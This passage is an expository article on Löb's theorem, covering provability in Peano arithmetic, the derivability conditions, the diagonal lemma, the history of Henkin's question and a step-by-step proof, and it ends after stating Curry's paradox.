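# Löb's theorem and statements that depend on each other's provability

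## How arithmetic can say that a statement is provable

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about formal systems that can describe their own proofs. It states that if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", then arithmetic proves P. Martin Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) contains the theorem and its proof. The logician Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. The theorem later became the characteristic axiom of provability logic, which treats "it is provable that" as an operator on sentences. Decision theorists then took it up because it bears on cases where several statements, or several computer programs, each depend on what can be proved about another.

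Suppose Ann and Ben have a contract to sign. Ann says she will sign if it can be proved that Ben will sign, and Ben says he will sign if it can be proved that Ann will sign. If both keep their word, does either of them sign?

If both sign, nobody has broken a promise. The same seems true if neither signs, since each promised to sign only if a certain proof exists, and perhaps none does. Looking for the proof doesn't obviously help. The natural way to prove that Ben signs is to show that Ann's signing is provable, and the natural way to prove that Ann signs is to show that Ben's is. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied two programs in much the same position and remarked that joint cooperation and joint refusal both seem consistent at first. Whether Ann and Ben sign does have a definite answer, but only once "it can be proved"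 has a definite meaning.

### Peano arithmetic and codes for proofs

A proof is always a proof from some stock of axioms. For the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … the standard stock is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a sign for zero, a sign ′ for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for all), ∃ (there is). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists seven basic axioms. Zero comes next after nothing; different numbers have different successors; every number except zero is a successor; and four equations compute sums and products step by step, beginning with x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. To these PA adds induction, for every formula φ of the language:

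φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀xφ(x)

If zero has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. There are infinitely many axioms of this form, one for each φ, but checking whether a given formula is one of them is routine.

A PA-proof is a finite list of formulas. Each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, chiefly modus ponens, which derives Q from P and P → Q. The notation ⊢ P means that some PA-proof ends in P.

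So far PA concerns only numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel had the idea of using numbers to represent formulas. In a simplified version of his scheme, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2. The formula 0=0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Raising successive primes to those powers and multiplying the results encodes the sequence as a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone who knows the scheme can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it becomes a list of code numbers, which the same method turns into one number. The details of the scheme don't matter, provided that a machine could carry out the coding and decoding.

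A computer can check a proof by going down its list of formulas and seeing whether each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. It can therefore decide whether the number p is the code of a proof of the formula with code x, and PA has a formula Prf(p, x) that matches this relation case by case. We write ⌜P⌝ for the numeral for the code of P. If the number n codes a proof of P, then ⊢ Prf(n, ⌜P⌝); otherwise, ⊢ ¬Prf(n, ⌜P⌝).

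Provability is then one quantifier away. The sentence □P, read "box P", abbreviates

∃p Prf(p, ⌜P⌝)

or in words: there is a number that codes a PA-proof of P. The abbreviation is convenient and slightly misleading, as the course text *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns, because P itself does not occur inside □P; only the numeral for its code does. Boxes can nest all the same. *A primer on provability logic* reads such formulas from the inside out: first turn P into a sentence of arithmetic, then □P into the arithmetical sentence that P is provable in PA, then □□P into the arithmetical sentence that □P is provable in PA.

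### Proving a sentence and stating that it is provable

The signs ⊢ and □ both concern provability, and confusing them is an easy mistake. A mathematician uses ⊢ P to make a claim about PA from outside it, whereas □P is a sentence inside PA, a long formula about numbers.

To establish ⊢ 0=0, one writes out a proof of a line or two. The sentence □(0=0), by contrast, is a formula containing the numeral for 90, the code of 0=0 in the toy coding. It states that some number stands in the relation Prf to 90. This formula can appear on a line of a PA-proof, on either side of an arrow, after a negation sign or inside another box, whereas the sign ⊢ cannot appear in any of these places. A box can also precede a false sentence. For example, □(0=1) is a sentence of PA, though it is itself false if PA is consistent.

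□P is true exactly when ⊢ P holds. It does not follow that PA proves every connection between the two that an outsider can see, and a good deal of what makes Löb's theorem surprising comes from that gap. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, an illustrated blog post, names five things that its author learned to keep apart while studying logic: a sentence, its being true, the same sentence in quotation marks, a proof of it, and a proof that the quoted sentence has a proof. (A point of notation: ⊢ governs everything to its right, so ⊢ □P → □Q means that PA proves the whole conditional.)

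### The three derivability conditions

Very little of the coding is needed once it is in place. Almost all reasoning about □ runs on three properties, the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first, more cumbersome set in a textbook of 1939, and Löb's note led to the form that logicians use now, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states for PA. For all sentences P and Q:

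- Necessitation: from ⊢ P, infer ⊢ □P.
- Distribution: ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □P → □□P.

Necessitation holds because PA can verify any particular proof. Suppose ⊢ P. Then P has a proof with some code n, and PA proves Prf(n, ⌜P⌝). PA therefore also proves that such a code exists, so ⊢ ∃p Prf(p, ⌜P⌝), which is ⊢ □P.

Distribution holds because we can combine a proof of P → Q with a proof of P to get a proof of Q. We write one after the other and add Q as the last line, by modus ponens. The corresponding calculation takes the codes of the two proofs and returns the code of the new one, and PA proves that this calculation always works.

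Internal necessitation is the laborious one. It amounts to carrying out the argument for necessitation inside PA, for an arbitrary proof instead of a given one, and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the cost at about a dozen pages of tedious work. Löb has a shorter route that starts from other properties of provability that Hilbert and Bernays had already established. Let f be a function that one computes by a fixed recipe. PA proves that whenever f(x) = 0, the equation for that particular x is itself provable. But a proof of the equation for one x yields a proof that some x satisfies it. So PA proves:

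∃x(f(x) = 0) → □∃x(f(x) = 0)

□P also has the form ∃x(f(x) = 0), because it means that some number passes a mechanical test for being a proof of P. Substituting □P for ∃x(f(x) = 0) gives □P → □□P.

These three conditions are facts about provability from which one can argue without returning to the details of the coding. They do not define provability, because other properties satisfy them too. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* includes an exercise to show that all three hold for the property "is the code of a sentence", which has nothing to do with proof.

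### Why necessitation applies only to theorems

Distribution and internal necessitation each give a conditional that PA proves, whereas necessitation is the rule that if PA proves P, it also proves □P. PA does not in general prove the conditional P → □P.

The distinction matters most when a proof makes a temporary assumption. Mathematicians often prove a conditional by assuming its first half, deriving the second, and then dropping the assumption. If necessitation allowed a proof that assumes P to continue with □P, dropping the assumption would give P → □P for any P. But □P means that P is provable from the axioms of PA, and assuming P does not make it one of those axioms. Someone who assumes Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) to see what follows has not shown that PA proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore restricts the step from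 A to □A, in provability logic, to derivations without assumptions.

Under the assumption □P, however, we can derive □□P by modus ponens, since □P → □□P is already a theorem. Each step requires checking whether the line is a theorem or depends on an assumption. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* includes an exercise in which a mistake of this kind, turning a rule about theorems into a conditional, leads to the conclusion that 2 = 1.

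P → □P is provable when P states that some number passes a mechanical test, as in Löb's argument above. The diagonal lemma will give a sentence for which P → □P fails.

### Splitting a box over "and"

If PA proves the conjunction of A and B, it proves each of them, and PA proves this about itself. This result can be derived from the conditions, and it is needed whenever an argument involves several statements at once.

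1. ⊢ (A ∧ B) → A, by ordinary logic.
2. ⊢ □((A ∧ B) → A), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. ⊢ □((A ∧ B) → A) → (□(A ∧ B) → □A), by distribution.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → □A, from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.
5. ⊢ (A ∧ B) → B, by ordinary logic.
6. ⊢ □((A ∧ B) → B), from line 5 by necessitation.
7. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → □B, from line 6 and distribution.
8. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), from lines 4 and 7.

Lines 2 and 6 apply necessitation, each time to a theorem of pure logic proved without assumptions. Barasz and colleagues use line 8 in their main proof and call it a tautology, which is slightly loose, because propositional logic alone cannot be used to analyze the formula inside a box.

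The method in lines 1 to 4 also works for any provable conditional. If ⊢ P → Q, then boxing the whole conditional and distributing the box gives ⊢ □P → □Q. The same method proves the converse of line 8. Boxing ⊢ A → (B → (A ∧ B)) and distributing twice gives ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → □(A ∧ B).

### The diagonal lemma

Ann's promise mentions a proof about Ben, and Ben's mentions a proof about Ann. To model such promises in arithmetic one needs sentences that refer, directly or in a loop, to their own provability. The diagonal lemma supplies them. For every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

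⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝)

D is provably equivalent to the statement that D's own code has the property F. Logicians call D a fixed point of F.

D contains a description of its own code, not the numeral for it, because under the usual coding schemes no sentence can contain the numeral for its own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the proof in full.

Consider the operation of putting a numeral into a formula. If m is the code of a formula with a free variable, let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of the variable. If m codes the formula x=0 and n is 3, for instance, then sub(m, n) codes the false sentence 0′′′=0. This is mechanical, so PA has a formula S(m, n, y) for "y is sub(m, n)". And nothing prevents n from being m: a formula can receive its own code. Now define

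B(x) := ∃y[F(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]

B(x) means that the sentence we get by putting x into the formula with code x has the property F. B(x) is an ordinary formula, so it has a code, k. Let D be the sentence B(k).

D states that the result of putting k into the formula with code k has the property F. The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. So sub(k, k) is the code of D, and PA proves that ⌜D⌝ is the only y for which S(k, k, y) holds. Hence ⊢ D ↔ ∃y[F(y) ∧ y = ⌜D⌝], which simplifies to ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝), as required.

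The construction isn't circular, because the formula B(x) comes first, then its code k, and then D. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* gives an English sentence built the same way, which describes a substitution that produces that very sentence. The lemma guarantees that D and F(⌜D⌝) provably agree in truth value, but not that they mean the same thing, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about saying that D "says of itself" that it has the property F.

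Gödel's own use of the construction took F to be "is not provable". This yields a sentence G, the Gödel sentence, with

⊢ G ↔ ¬□G

If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence G ↔ ¬□G, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof, which makes ¬□G true and therefore G true. P → □P then fails when P is G, because G is true and □G is false. PA also doesn't prove G → □G, as long as it proves no falsehoods. If it did, it could combine this with G → ¬□G to prove ¬G, and then use the equivalence to prove □G, which is false. G also shows that a box does not split over "or" as it does over "and". PA proves G ∨ ¬G, as it proves every sentence of that form, but as long as it proves no falsehoods, it proves neither G nor ¬G.

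For Ann and Ben, we instead take F to be "it is provable that this is provable". The lemma gives a sentence A with ⊢ A ↔ □□A. If B is the sentence □A, then ⊢ A ↔ □B and ⊢ B ↔ □A. If A stands for "Ann signs" and B for "Ben signs", each signs exactly when it is provable that the other signs. The puzzle is now whether A is a theorem of PA.

### Consistency, soundness and the systems above PA

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, since contradictions aren't true, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods.

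Consistency has a simple expression inside PA. Let ⊥ stand for some fixed absurdity such as 0=1. Then ¬□⊥ states that PA does not prove ⊥, and because everything follows from an absurdity, this is the same as PA's being consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. The derivability conditions give a short proof, with G as above:

1. ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥), because ⊢ G → ¬□G.
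2. ⊢ □G → □(□G → ⊥), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 2 by distribution.
4. ⊢ □G → □□G, by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □G → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4.

The contrapositive of line 5 is ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, and ¬□G is equivalent to G. So if PA proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

The result depends on how "provable" is written in the language of arithmetic. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial substitute, under which P counts as provable when P has a proof and no proof of ¬P has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, this holds of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, PA proves its own consistency when consistency is defined with Rosser's formula. The formula must therefore violate at least one of the derivability conditions, so arguments that rest on those conditions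 do not carry over to it.

The second incompleteness theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a system that is consistent if PA is, even though the added axiom is false.

If we instead add the true sentence ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent, we get PA+1. PA+2 is PA+1 together with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. This axiom can also be written with the box for plain PA. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA derives a contradiction from ¬□⊥, which means that PA proves □⊥. The axiom is therefore ¬□□⊥. Barasz and colleagues continue in the same way, with one more box at each level, and write PA+n for the system at level n. If PA is sound, ¬□⊥ is true, so PA+1 is sound and therefore consistent, and the same argument applies at each later level. No system in the sequence proves its own consistency,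 because the second incompleteness theorem applies to each of them.

The step from PA to PA+1 matters when an argument relies on a sentence having no proof in PA. PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, but if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5. The same is true of every other sentence. For any P, ⊢ ⊥ → P, so ⊢ □⊥ → □P, and a proof of ¬□P would therefore yield a proof of ¬□⊥. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, from which it proves ¬□(2 + 2 = 5). Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that refuses to cooperate whatever its opponent does. PA proves that this program refuses, but proving that PA has no proof that the program cooperates requires PA+1.

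## What Löb's theorem says

### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and if PA is consistent, G has no proof. In 1952 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* printed a problem from Leon Henkin about the opposite case. For any standard formal system of arithmetic, one can construct a formula with code q stating that the formula with code q is provable. Henkin asked whether this formula is provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable in the system).

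Call the formula H. The diagonal lemma, with F taken to be "is provable", gives ⊢ H ↔ □H. In the contract example, H is the promise that remains when Ben drops out, which is that Ann will sign if it is provable that Ann will sign. The argument about G doesn't settle whether PA proves H, because it yields no contradiction in either case. If PA proves H, it also proves □H, as the equivalence requires. If PA doesn't prove H, then □H is false, so H is false too.

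If PA is consistent, it cannot refute H. A proof of ¬H would yield a proof of ¬□H, and a consistent PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), think that Henkin had probably noticed this, since he offered only "provable" and "independent" as answers.

They also find Henkin's question a little naive. Codings and proof systems differ, and there are many ways to write "provable" as a formula. Each choice produces a different H, and in 1952 nobody had a reason to expect the same answer for all of them. Henkin wanted a sentence that expresses its own provability, but he didn't define "expresses". He can't have meant only that PA proves the sentence equivalent to its own provability, because 0=0 meets that condition. PA proves both 0=0 and □(0=0), so it proves that they are equivalent.

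### Kreisel's reply

The logician Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula one uses for "provable". He proposed that a formula expresses provability if, for every number n, n is the code of a theorem exactly when PA proves that the formula holds of n. He then constructed two formulas that meet this condition. One leads to a provable Henkin sentence and the other to a refutable one. Henkin suggested simpler versions of both, which Kreisel put in his footnotes.

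Write Bew(x), from the German *beweisbar*, for the usual formula ∃p Prf(p, x), so that □P is Bew(⌜P⌝). A variant of the diagonal construction gives a term t, a description of a number, such that

⊢ t = ⌜t = t ∨ Bew(t)⌝

(This requires symbols for a few more computable functions, which one can add to PA without changing what it proves in its old language.) Now define

Bew₁(x) := x = t ∨ Bew(x)

Substituting t for x in Bew₁(x) gives the sentence t = t ∨ Bew(t), whose code is t. This sentence, Bew₁(t), therefore expresses its own provability in the sense of Bew₁. It is provable because its first disjunct, t = t, is provable.

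For the refutable example, choose t so that ⊢ t = ⌜t ≠ t ∧ Bew(t)⌝, and define

Bew₂(x) := x ≠ t ∧ Bew(x)

Bew₂(t) is then the sentence t ≠ t ∧ Bew(t), which again has code t. PA refutes it, because PA refutes t ≠ t.

If PA is sound, Bew passes Kreisel's test, and so do Bew₁ and Bew₂. Each of these two formulas treats only one sentence specially: Bew₁(t), which is provable, and Bew₂(t), which is not. Both sentences are about themselves, so each is provable exactly when the sentence it is about is provable, as the test requires.

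Henkin reviewed Kreisel's paper in 1954 and rejected the examples. He objected that the first formula holds of the right numbers but has the wrong meaning, since "provable, or identical to this particular number" does not mean "provable". He also objected that Kreisel had left open whether the Henkin sentence for Bew, the obvious formula for provability, is provable. Henkin was clearly right about this, because the answers in both examples come from t = t and t ≠ t and do not depend on Bew. His wider complaint relied on a notion of what a formula expresses. He wanted an axiomatic theory of that notion, but according to Halbach and Visser, it never appeared.

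### Löb's answer

Martin Löb gave the answer for Bew in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954, and in print the following year. H is provable. His first version of the paper dealt only with Henkin's problem, and Löb credits the general formulation to a suggestion from the referee. Albert Visser later asked Kreisel who the referee had been. Kreisel said that it must have been Henkin, and Henkin confirmed it when Visser asked him. The man who posed the problem therefore also suggested the theorem's general form, which applies to every sentence P:

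if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. This answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and therefore it proves H.

The same argument shows that every sentence provably equivalent to its own provability is a theorem of PA. PA therefore proves all such sentences equivalent to each other and to 0=0, the trivial example that Henkin cannot have meant.

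This also deals with the many possible choices of coding and formula. Löb needed only some conditions that every reasonable formula for provability satisfies, not an account of what it is for a formula to express provability. It doesn't matter if unreasonable formulas, such as x = x, satisfy the conditions too. If □P meant that the code of P is equal to itself, □P would always be provable, □P → P would be equivalent to P, and Löb's theorem would reduce to "if ⊢ P, then ⊢ P". Kreisel needed his test to exclude unreasonable formulas, because his "it depends" answers Henkin only if every formula that passes really expresses provability. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) describes the two approaches as quite different in nature, since Kreisel's condition requires only that the right instances be theorems, whereas the derivability conditions describe the role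 that "provable" plays in a theory.

Bew₂ passes the first kind of test but fails the second, because it violates distribution. Let K be the refutable sentence with code t. PA proves ⊥ → K, as it proves every sentence of the form ⊥ → Q, so it proves Bew₂(⌜⊥ → K⌝). If distribution held for Bew₂, PA would prove Bew₂(⌜⊥⌝) → Bew₂(⌜K⌝). But PA refutes Bew₂(⌜K⌝), so it would refute Bew₂(⌜⊥⌝). Since Bew₂(⌜⊥⌝) is equivalent to Bew(⌜⊥⌝), PA would then prove its own consistency.

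Even Bew₂ yields a provable sentence if one applies the diagonal lemma to it in the usual way. The lemma gives a sentence D, different from K, with ⊢ D ↔ Bew₂(⌜D⌝). Bew₂ and Bew agree about D, so ⊢ D ↔ □D, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ D. The refutability of Kreisel's sentence therefore depends on how he constructed it as well as on the formula. Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, examine how the status of such sentences depends on the coding, the formula and the method used to find the fixed point. They also found a formula that passes Kreisel's test and gives a refutable sentence by the standard construction, so his answer, "it depends", still holds if one accepts his test.

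### The theorem as a sentence of arithmetic

The rule "if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P" is a claim about PA from outside. PA also proves a version of it, for every P:

⊢ □(□P → P) → □P

In words, if it is provable that P follows from its own provability, then P is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Löb with this form too, although his paper states only the rule. This form first appeared as a principle of modal logic in 1963, in a paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not cover arithmetic.

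Each form implies the other. To derive the rule from the sentence form, suppose ⊢ □P → P. Necessitation gives ⊢ □(□P → P), and the sentence form then gives ⊢ □P. Modus ponens with ⊢ □P → P gives ⊢ P.

For the other direction, let L be the sentence □(□P → P) → □P. Halbach and Visser show that PA proves the provability-conditional for L:

1. ⊢ □L → (□□(□P → P) → □□P), by distribution.
2. ⊢ □(□P → P) → □□(□P → P), by internal necessitation.
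3. ⊢ □(□P → P) → (□□P → □P), by distribution.
4. ⊢ □L → (□(□P → P) → □P), from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ L, from line 4 by Löb's rule.

Line 4 is ⊢ □L → L written out, so the rule applies to it directly.

The outer boxes in the sentence form are essential. Without them, the formula is (□P → P) → P, which PA does not prove for every P. If P is ⊥, this formula is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, and a sound system doesn't prove that.

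### Four claims about provability and truth

It is easy to misread Löb's theorem by running together claims that look alike. They hold under quite different conditions.

| Claim | When it holds |
|---|---|
| □P → P is true | For every P, if PA is sound |
| ⊢ □P → P | Only for those P that PA proves |
| If ⊢ □P, then ⊢ P | For every P, if PA proves no false sentence of the form □P |
| P → □P is true | When P is false or PA proves it |

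If PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so every provability-conditional is true. Löb's theorem concerns which of these conditionals PA proves, not whether they are true. The philosopher Graham Priest, in Inference (2021), calls the result surprising for this reason.

The rule that takes ⊢ □P to ⊢ P is also sound, but it applies only to theorems. If PA proves □P and □P is true, then some number codes a proof of P, so ⊢ P. This reasoning assumes that any sentence of the form □P that PA proves is true, which consistency alone doesn't guarantee. An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses PA with the added axiom □⊥, the earlier example of a system that is consistent but not sound. This system proves that ⊥ has a proof in PA, and hence that ⊥ has a proof in the system itself, since every PA-proof is also a proof there, but it does not prove ⊥.

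The rule "if ⊢ □P, then ⊢ P" doesn't make □P → P a theorem. When P is 2 + 2 = 5, the rule holds because PA, if sound, proves neither □P nor P. But PA doesn't prove □P → P for this P unless PA is inconsistent. Löb's theorem doesn't assume the rule. When we derived ⊢ P from the sentence form, the last step, from ⊢ □P to ⊢ P, used □P → P, which PA proves by hypothesis.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the converse, P → □P, which means that if P is true, then P is provable. Gödel's sentence G is the standard counterexample because it is true but unprovable.

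### What PA does not prove about its own proofs

The contrapositive of Löb's theorem is that if PA does not prove P, then it does not prove □P → P. PA can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P, so the implication doesn't help establish P.

The conditional "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" seems modest. But PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, so if it also proved the conditional, it would prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable, and thus prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem applies equally to sentences whose truth nobody has settled. Let P be Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians would accept a PA-proof of P as showing that P is true, without a separate argument that PA-proofs about even numbers are reliable. But if PA proved □P → P, which says that P is true if PA proves it, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

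The stronger system PA+1 easily proves □P → P when P is Goldbach's conjecture, although nobody knows whether P is true. If P is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a mechanical test confirms it, so ⊢ ¬P → □¬P. If P were provable and false, PA would therefore prove both P and ¬P, and PA proves this too: ⊢ (□P ∧ ¬P) → □⊥. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it rules out □P ∧ ¬P and proves □P → P. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the box still refers to proofs in PA while the conditional is a theorem of PA+1. The theorem restricts what a system proves about its own proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the same restriction applies to knowledge, if knowledge satisfies the conditions the theorem needs, and so it affects an agent's trust in its own proofs.

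Priest argues that if "prove" means something like "establish", these conditionals are true by the meaning of the word, and an axiom system meant to capture the truths of arithmetic should prove them. Some systems do prove them. These systems are inconsistent, since they prove both G and ¬G, but they use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. They also give up modus ponens, so Löb's proof fails in them, and Priest reports that nobody knows whether they prove Henkin's sentence. Modus ponens seems a lot to give up for the conditionals, since without it one can no longer derive Q from P and P → Q. None of this affects the theorem about PA, because PA has modus ponens.

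### The second incompleteness theorem as a special case

Let P be ⊥. The provability-conditional □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the sentence stating that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if ⊢ ¬□⊥, then ⊢ ⊥. So PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a course can therefore prove Löb's theorem first and obtain Gödel's as a corollary.

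The sentence form gives ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □⊥, so PA itself proves that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos, 1994) states both that theorem and this result in such words, taking ⊥ to be "two plus two is five".

Gödel noticed part of the negative reading in 1933, when he remarked in a short paper on intuitionistic logic that no system containing arithmetic proves □P → P for every P. If P is an absurdity, the system would then prove its own consistency. This shows that some of these conditionals are unprovable. Löb's theorem adds that whenever PA doesn't prove P, it doesn't prove □P → P either.

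The formula x = x also satisfies the derivability conditions, so the conditions alone don't guarantee that ¬□⊥ is about consistency. With x = x in place of Bew, ¬□⊥ would state that a certain number differs from itself, and it would be no surprise that PA doesn't prove it. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) therefore favours stating the second incompleteness theorem only for formulas that intuitively represent provability, and treating the step from the conditions to Löb's principle as a powerful lemma in its proof. This seems right, because the step doesn't depend on what the box means.

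### Proving a sentence from its own provability

The positive reading treats the theorem as a method of proof. To prove P, one may assume □P and derive P. Discharging the assumption gives ⊢ □P → P, and Löb's theorem then gives ⊢ P. An ordinary proof of P does not have □P as a premise. As usual, necessitation cannot be applied to any line that depends on □P.

The extra premise is little help in number theory. For example, PA does not supply the step from assuming that Goldbach's conjecture is provable to concluding that it is true. The premise helps when P is itself connected with what is provable. The simplest case is H, which was constructed so that PA proves that □H implies H.

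A small variation shows how far the method goes. Suppose Ann promises to sign if it is provable that she will sign and some further sentence E is true. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C, for "Ann signs", with

⊢ C ↔ (□C ∧ E)

If E is a theorem, such as 2 + 2 = 4, then ⊢ □C → C, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ C. If E is Goldbach's conjecture, assuming □C is not enough to derive C, because C also requires E. Löb's theorem does not remove this requirement, since ⊢ C → E and any proof of C would therefore give a proof of E. So PA proves C exactly when it proves Goldbach's conjecture. If PA is sound, Ann signs if and only if PA proves the conjecture, and the conjecture being true is not enough.

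## The proof of Löb's theorem, step by step

The argument about Ann's promise takes Löb's theorem as given. Proving the theorem requires the three derivability conditions, ordinary logic and one sentence built for the purpose. Suppose that ⊢ □P → P for some sentence P. Applied to the formula Bew(x) → P, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ (the Greek letter lambda) with

⊢ λ ↔ (□λ → P)

So λ is equivalent to "if λ is provable, then P". (Payor's lemma, a related result with a different hypothesis, needs no such sentence.)

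Löb first shows that if PA proves λ, then PA proves P. Suppose ⊢ λ. Necessitation gives ⊢ □λ, and the equivalence gives ⊢ □λ → P, so modus ponens gives ⊢ P. This argument works for every P, including false ones, and doesn't use the hypothesis ⊢ □P → P. The longest part of the proof carries out the same argument inside PA, where its conclusion is □λ → □P.

### Löb's derivation

1. ⊢ λ ↔ (□λ → P), by the diagonal lemma. λ holds exactly when its provability would imply P.
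2. ⊢ λ → (□λ → P), the left-to-right half of line 1. If λ holds and is provable, then P.
3. ⊢ □(λ → (□λ → P)), from line 2 by necessitation. PA proves that line 2 is provable.
4. ⊢ □λ → □(□λ → P), from line 3 by distribution. If λ has a proof, so does □λ → P.
5. ⊢ □(□λ → P) → (□□λ → □P), by distribution. A proof of □λ → P and a proof of □λ combine into a proof of P.
6. ⊢ □λ → (□□λ → □P), from lines 4 and 5. If λ has a proof, then a proof of □λ is all that is missing for a proof of P.
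7. ⊢ □λ → □□λ, by internal necessitation. If λ has a proof, so does □λ.
8. ⊢ □λ → □P, from lines 6 and 7. If λ is provable, so is P.
9. ⊢ □P → P, by hypothesis.
10. ⊢ □λ → P, from lines 8 and 9. If λ is provable, then P.
11. ⊢ (□λ → P) → λ, the right-to-left half of line 1.
12. ⊢ λ, from lines 10 and 11 by modus ponens.
13. ⊢ □λ, from line 12 by necessitation.
14. ⊢ P, from lines 10 and 13 by modus ponens.

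The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9, so the lines above it hold for every P. For example, if P is ⊥, then λ is equivalent to ¬□λ, so λ is a Gödel sentence G, and line 8 is the theorem □G → □⊥ from the proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses the equivalence λ ↔ (□λ → P) twice. Line 2 uses it from left to right, to work out what would follow if λ were provable. Line 11 uses it from right to left. PA has proved □λ → P by then, so it can also prove λ. Without this second use, the proof would stop at line 10 with □λ → P but no proof of λ.

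λ turns out to be less exotic than its construction suggests. A conditional follows from its second half, so ⊢ P → (□λ → P), and hence ⊢ P → λ. Necessitation and distribution turn this into ⊢ □P → □λ. Together with line 8 it shows that □λ and □P are provably equivalent, and putting □P for □λ in line 1 gives

⊢ λ ↔ (□P → P)

So λ is equivalent to □P → P, the hypothesis of the theorem. This proof still needs the diagonal lemma. If we used □P → P in place of λ from the start, line 8 would read □(□P → P) → □P, which is the sentence form of Löb's theorem and needs proof as much as the rule does.

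### Assuming the hypothesis instead of proving it

The derivation requires PA to prove □P → P. It isn't enough to assume □P → P for the sake of argument, and the exercise in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* that ends in 2 = 1 depends on confusing the two. The exercise uses the deduction theorem, which is the familiar principle that if F follows from an assumption H, then H → F is a theorem. If P followed from the assumption □P → P, we would have

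⊢ (□P → P) → P

for every P. A conditional with a false first half is true, so ¬□P implies □P → P, and we would get ⊢ ¬□P → P. Every unprovable sentence would be true. Since 2 = 1 is unprovable, 2 would equal 1.

The mistake is at line 13. When □P → P is only an assumption, line 12 depends on it, and necessitation doesn't apply to lines that depend on assumptions. The derivation is still correct as far as line 12, so the deduction theorem gives

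⊢ (□P → P) → λ

Applying necessitation and distribution to this weaker result gives ⊢ □(□P → P) → □λ. Combining this with line 8, ⊢ □λ → □P, gives the sentence form, ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

The derivation from Halbach and Visser in the last section reached the same sentence without λ, by applying Löb's rule to the sentence itself. It used the rule without examining the rule's proof. The derivation through λ shows that Löb's reasoning can be carried out in PA up to the conclusion that P is provable.

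### Curry's paradox

After the proof, Löb printed a paradox. For any sentence A, let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, A is true too". If B is true, then the conditional it states holds and so does its first half, so A is true. This shows that A is true if B is, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument works for any A, so every sentence is true.

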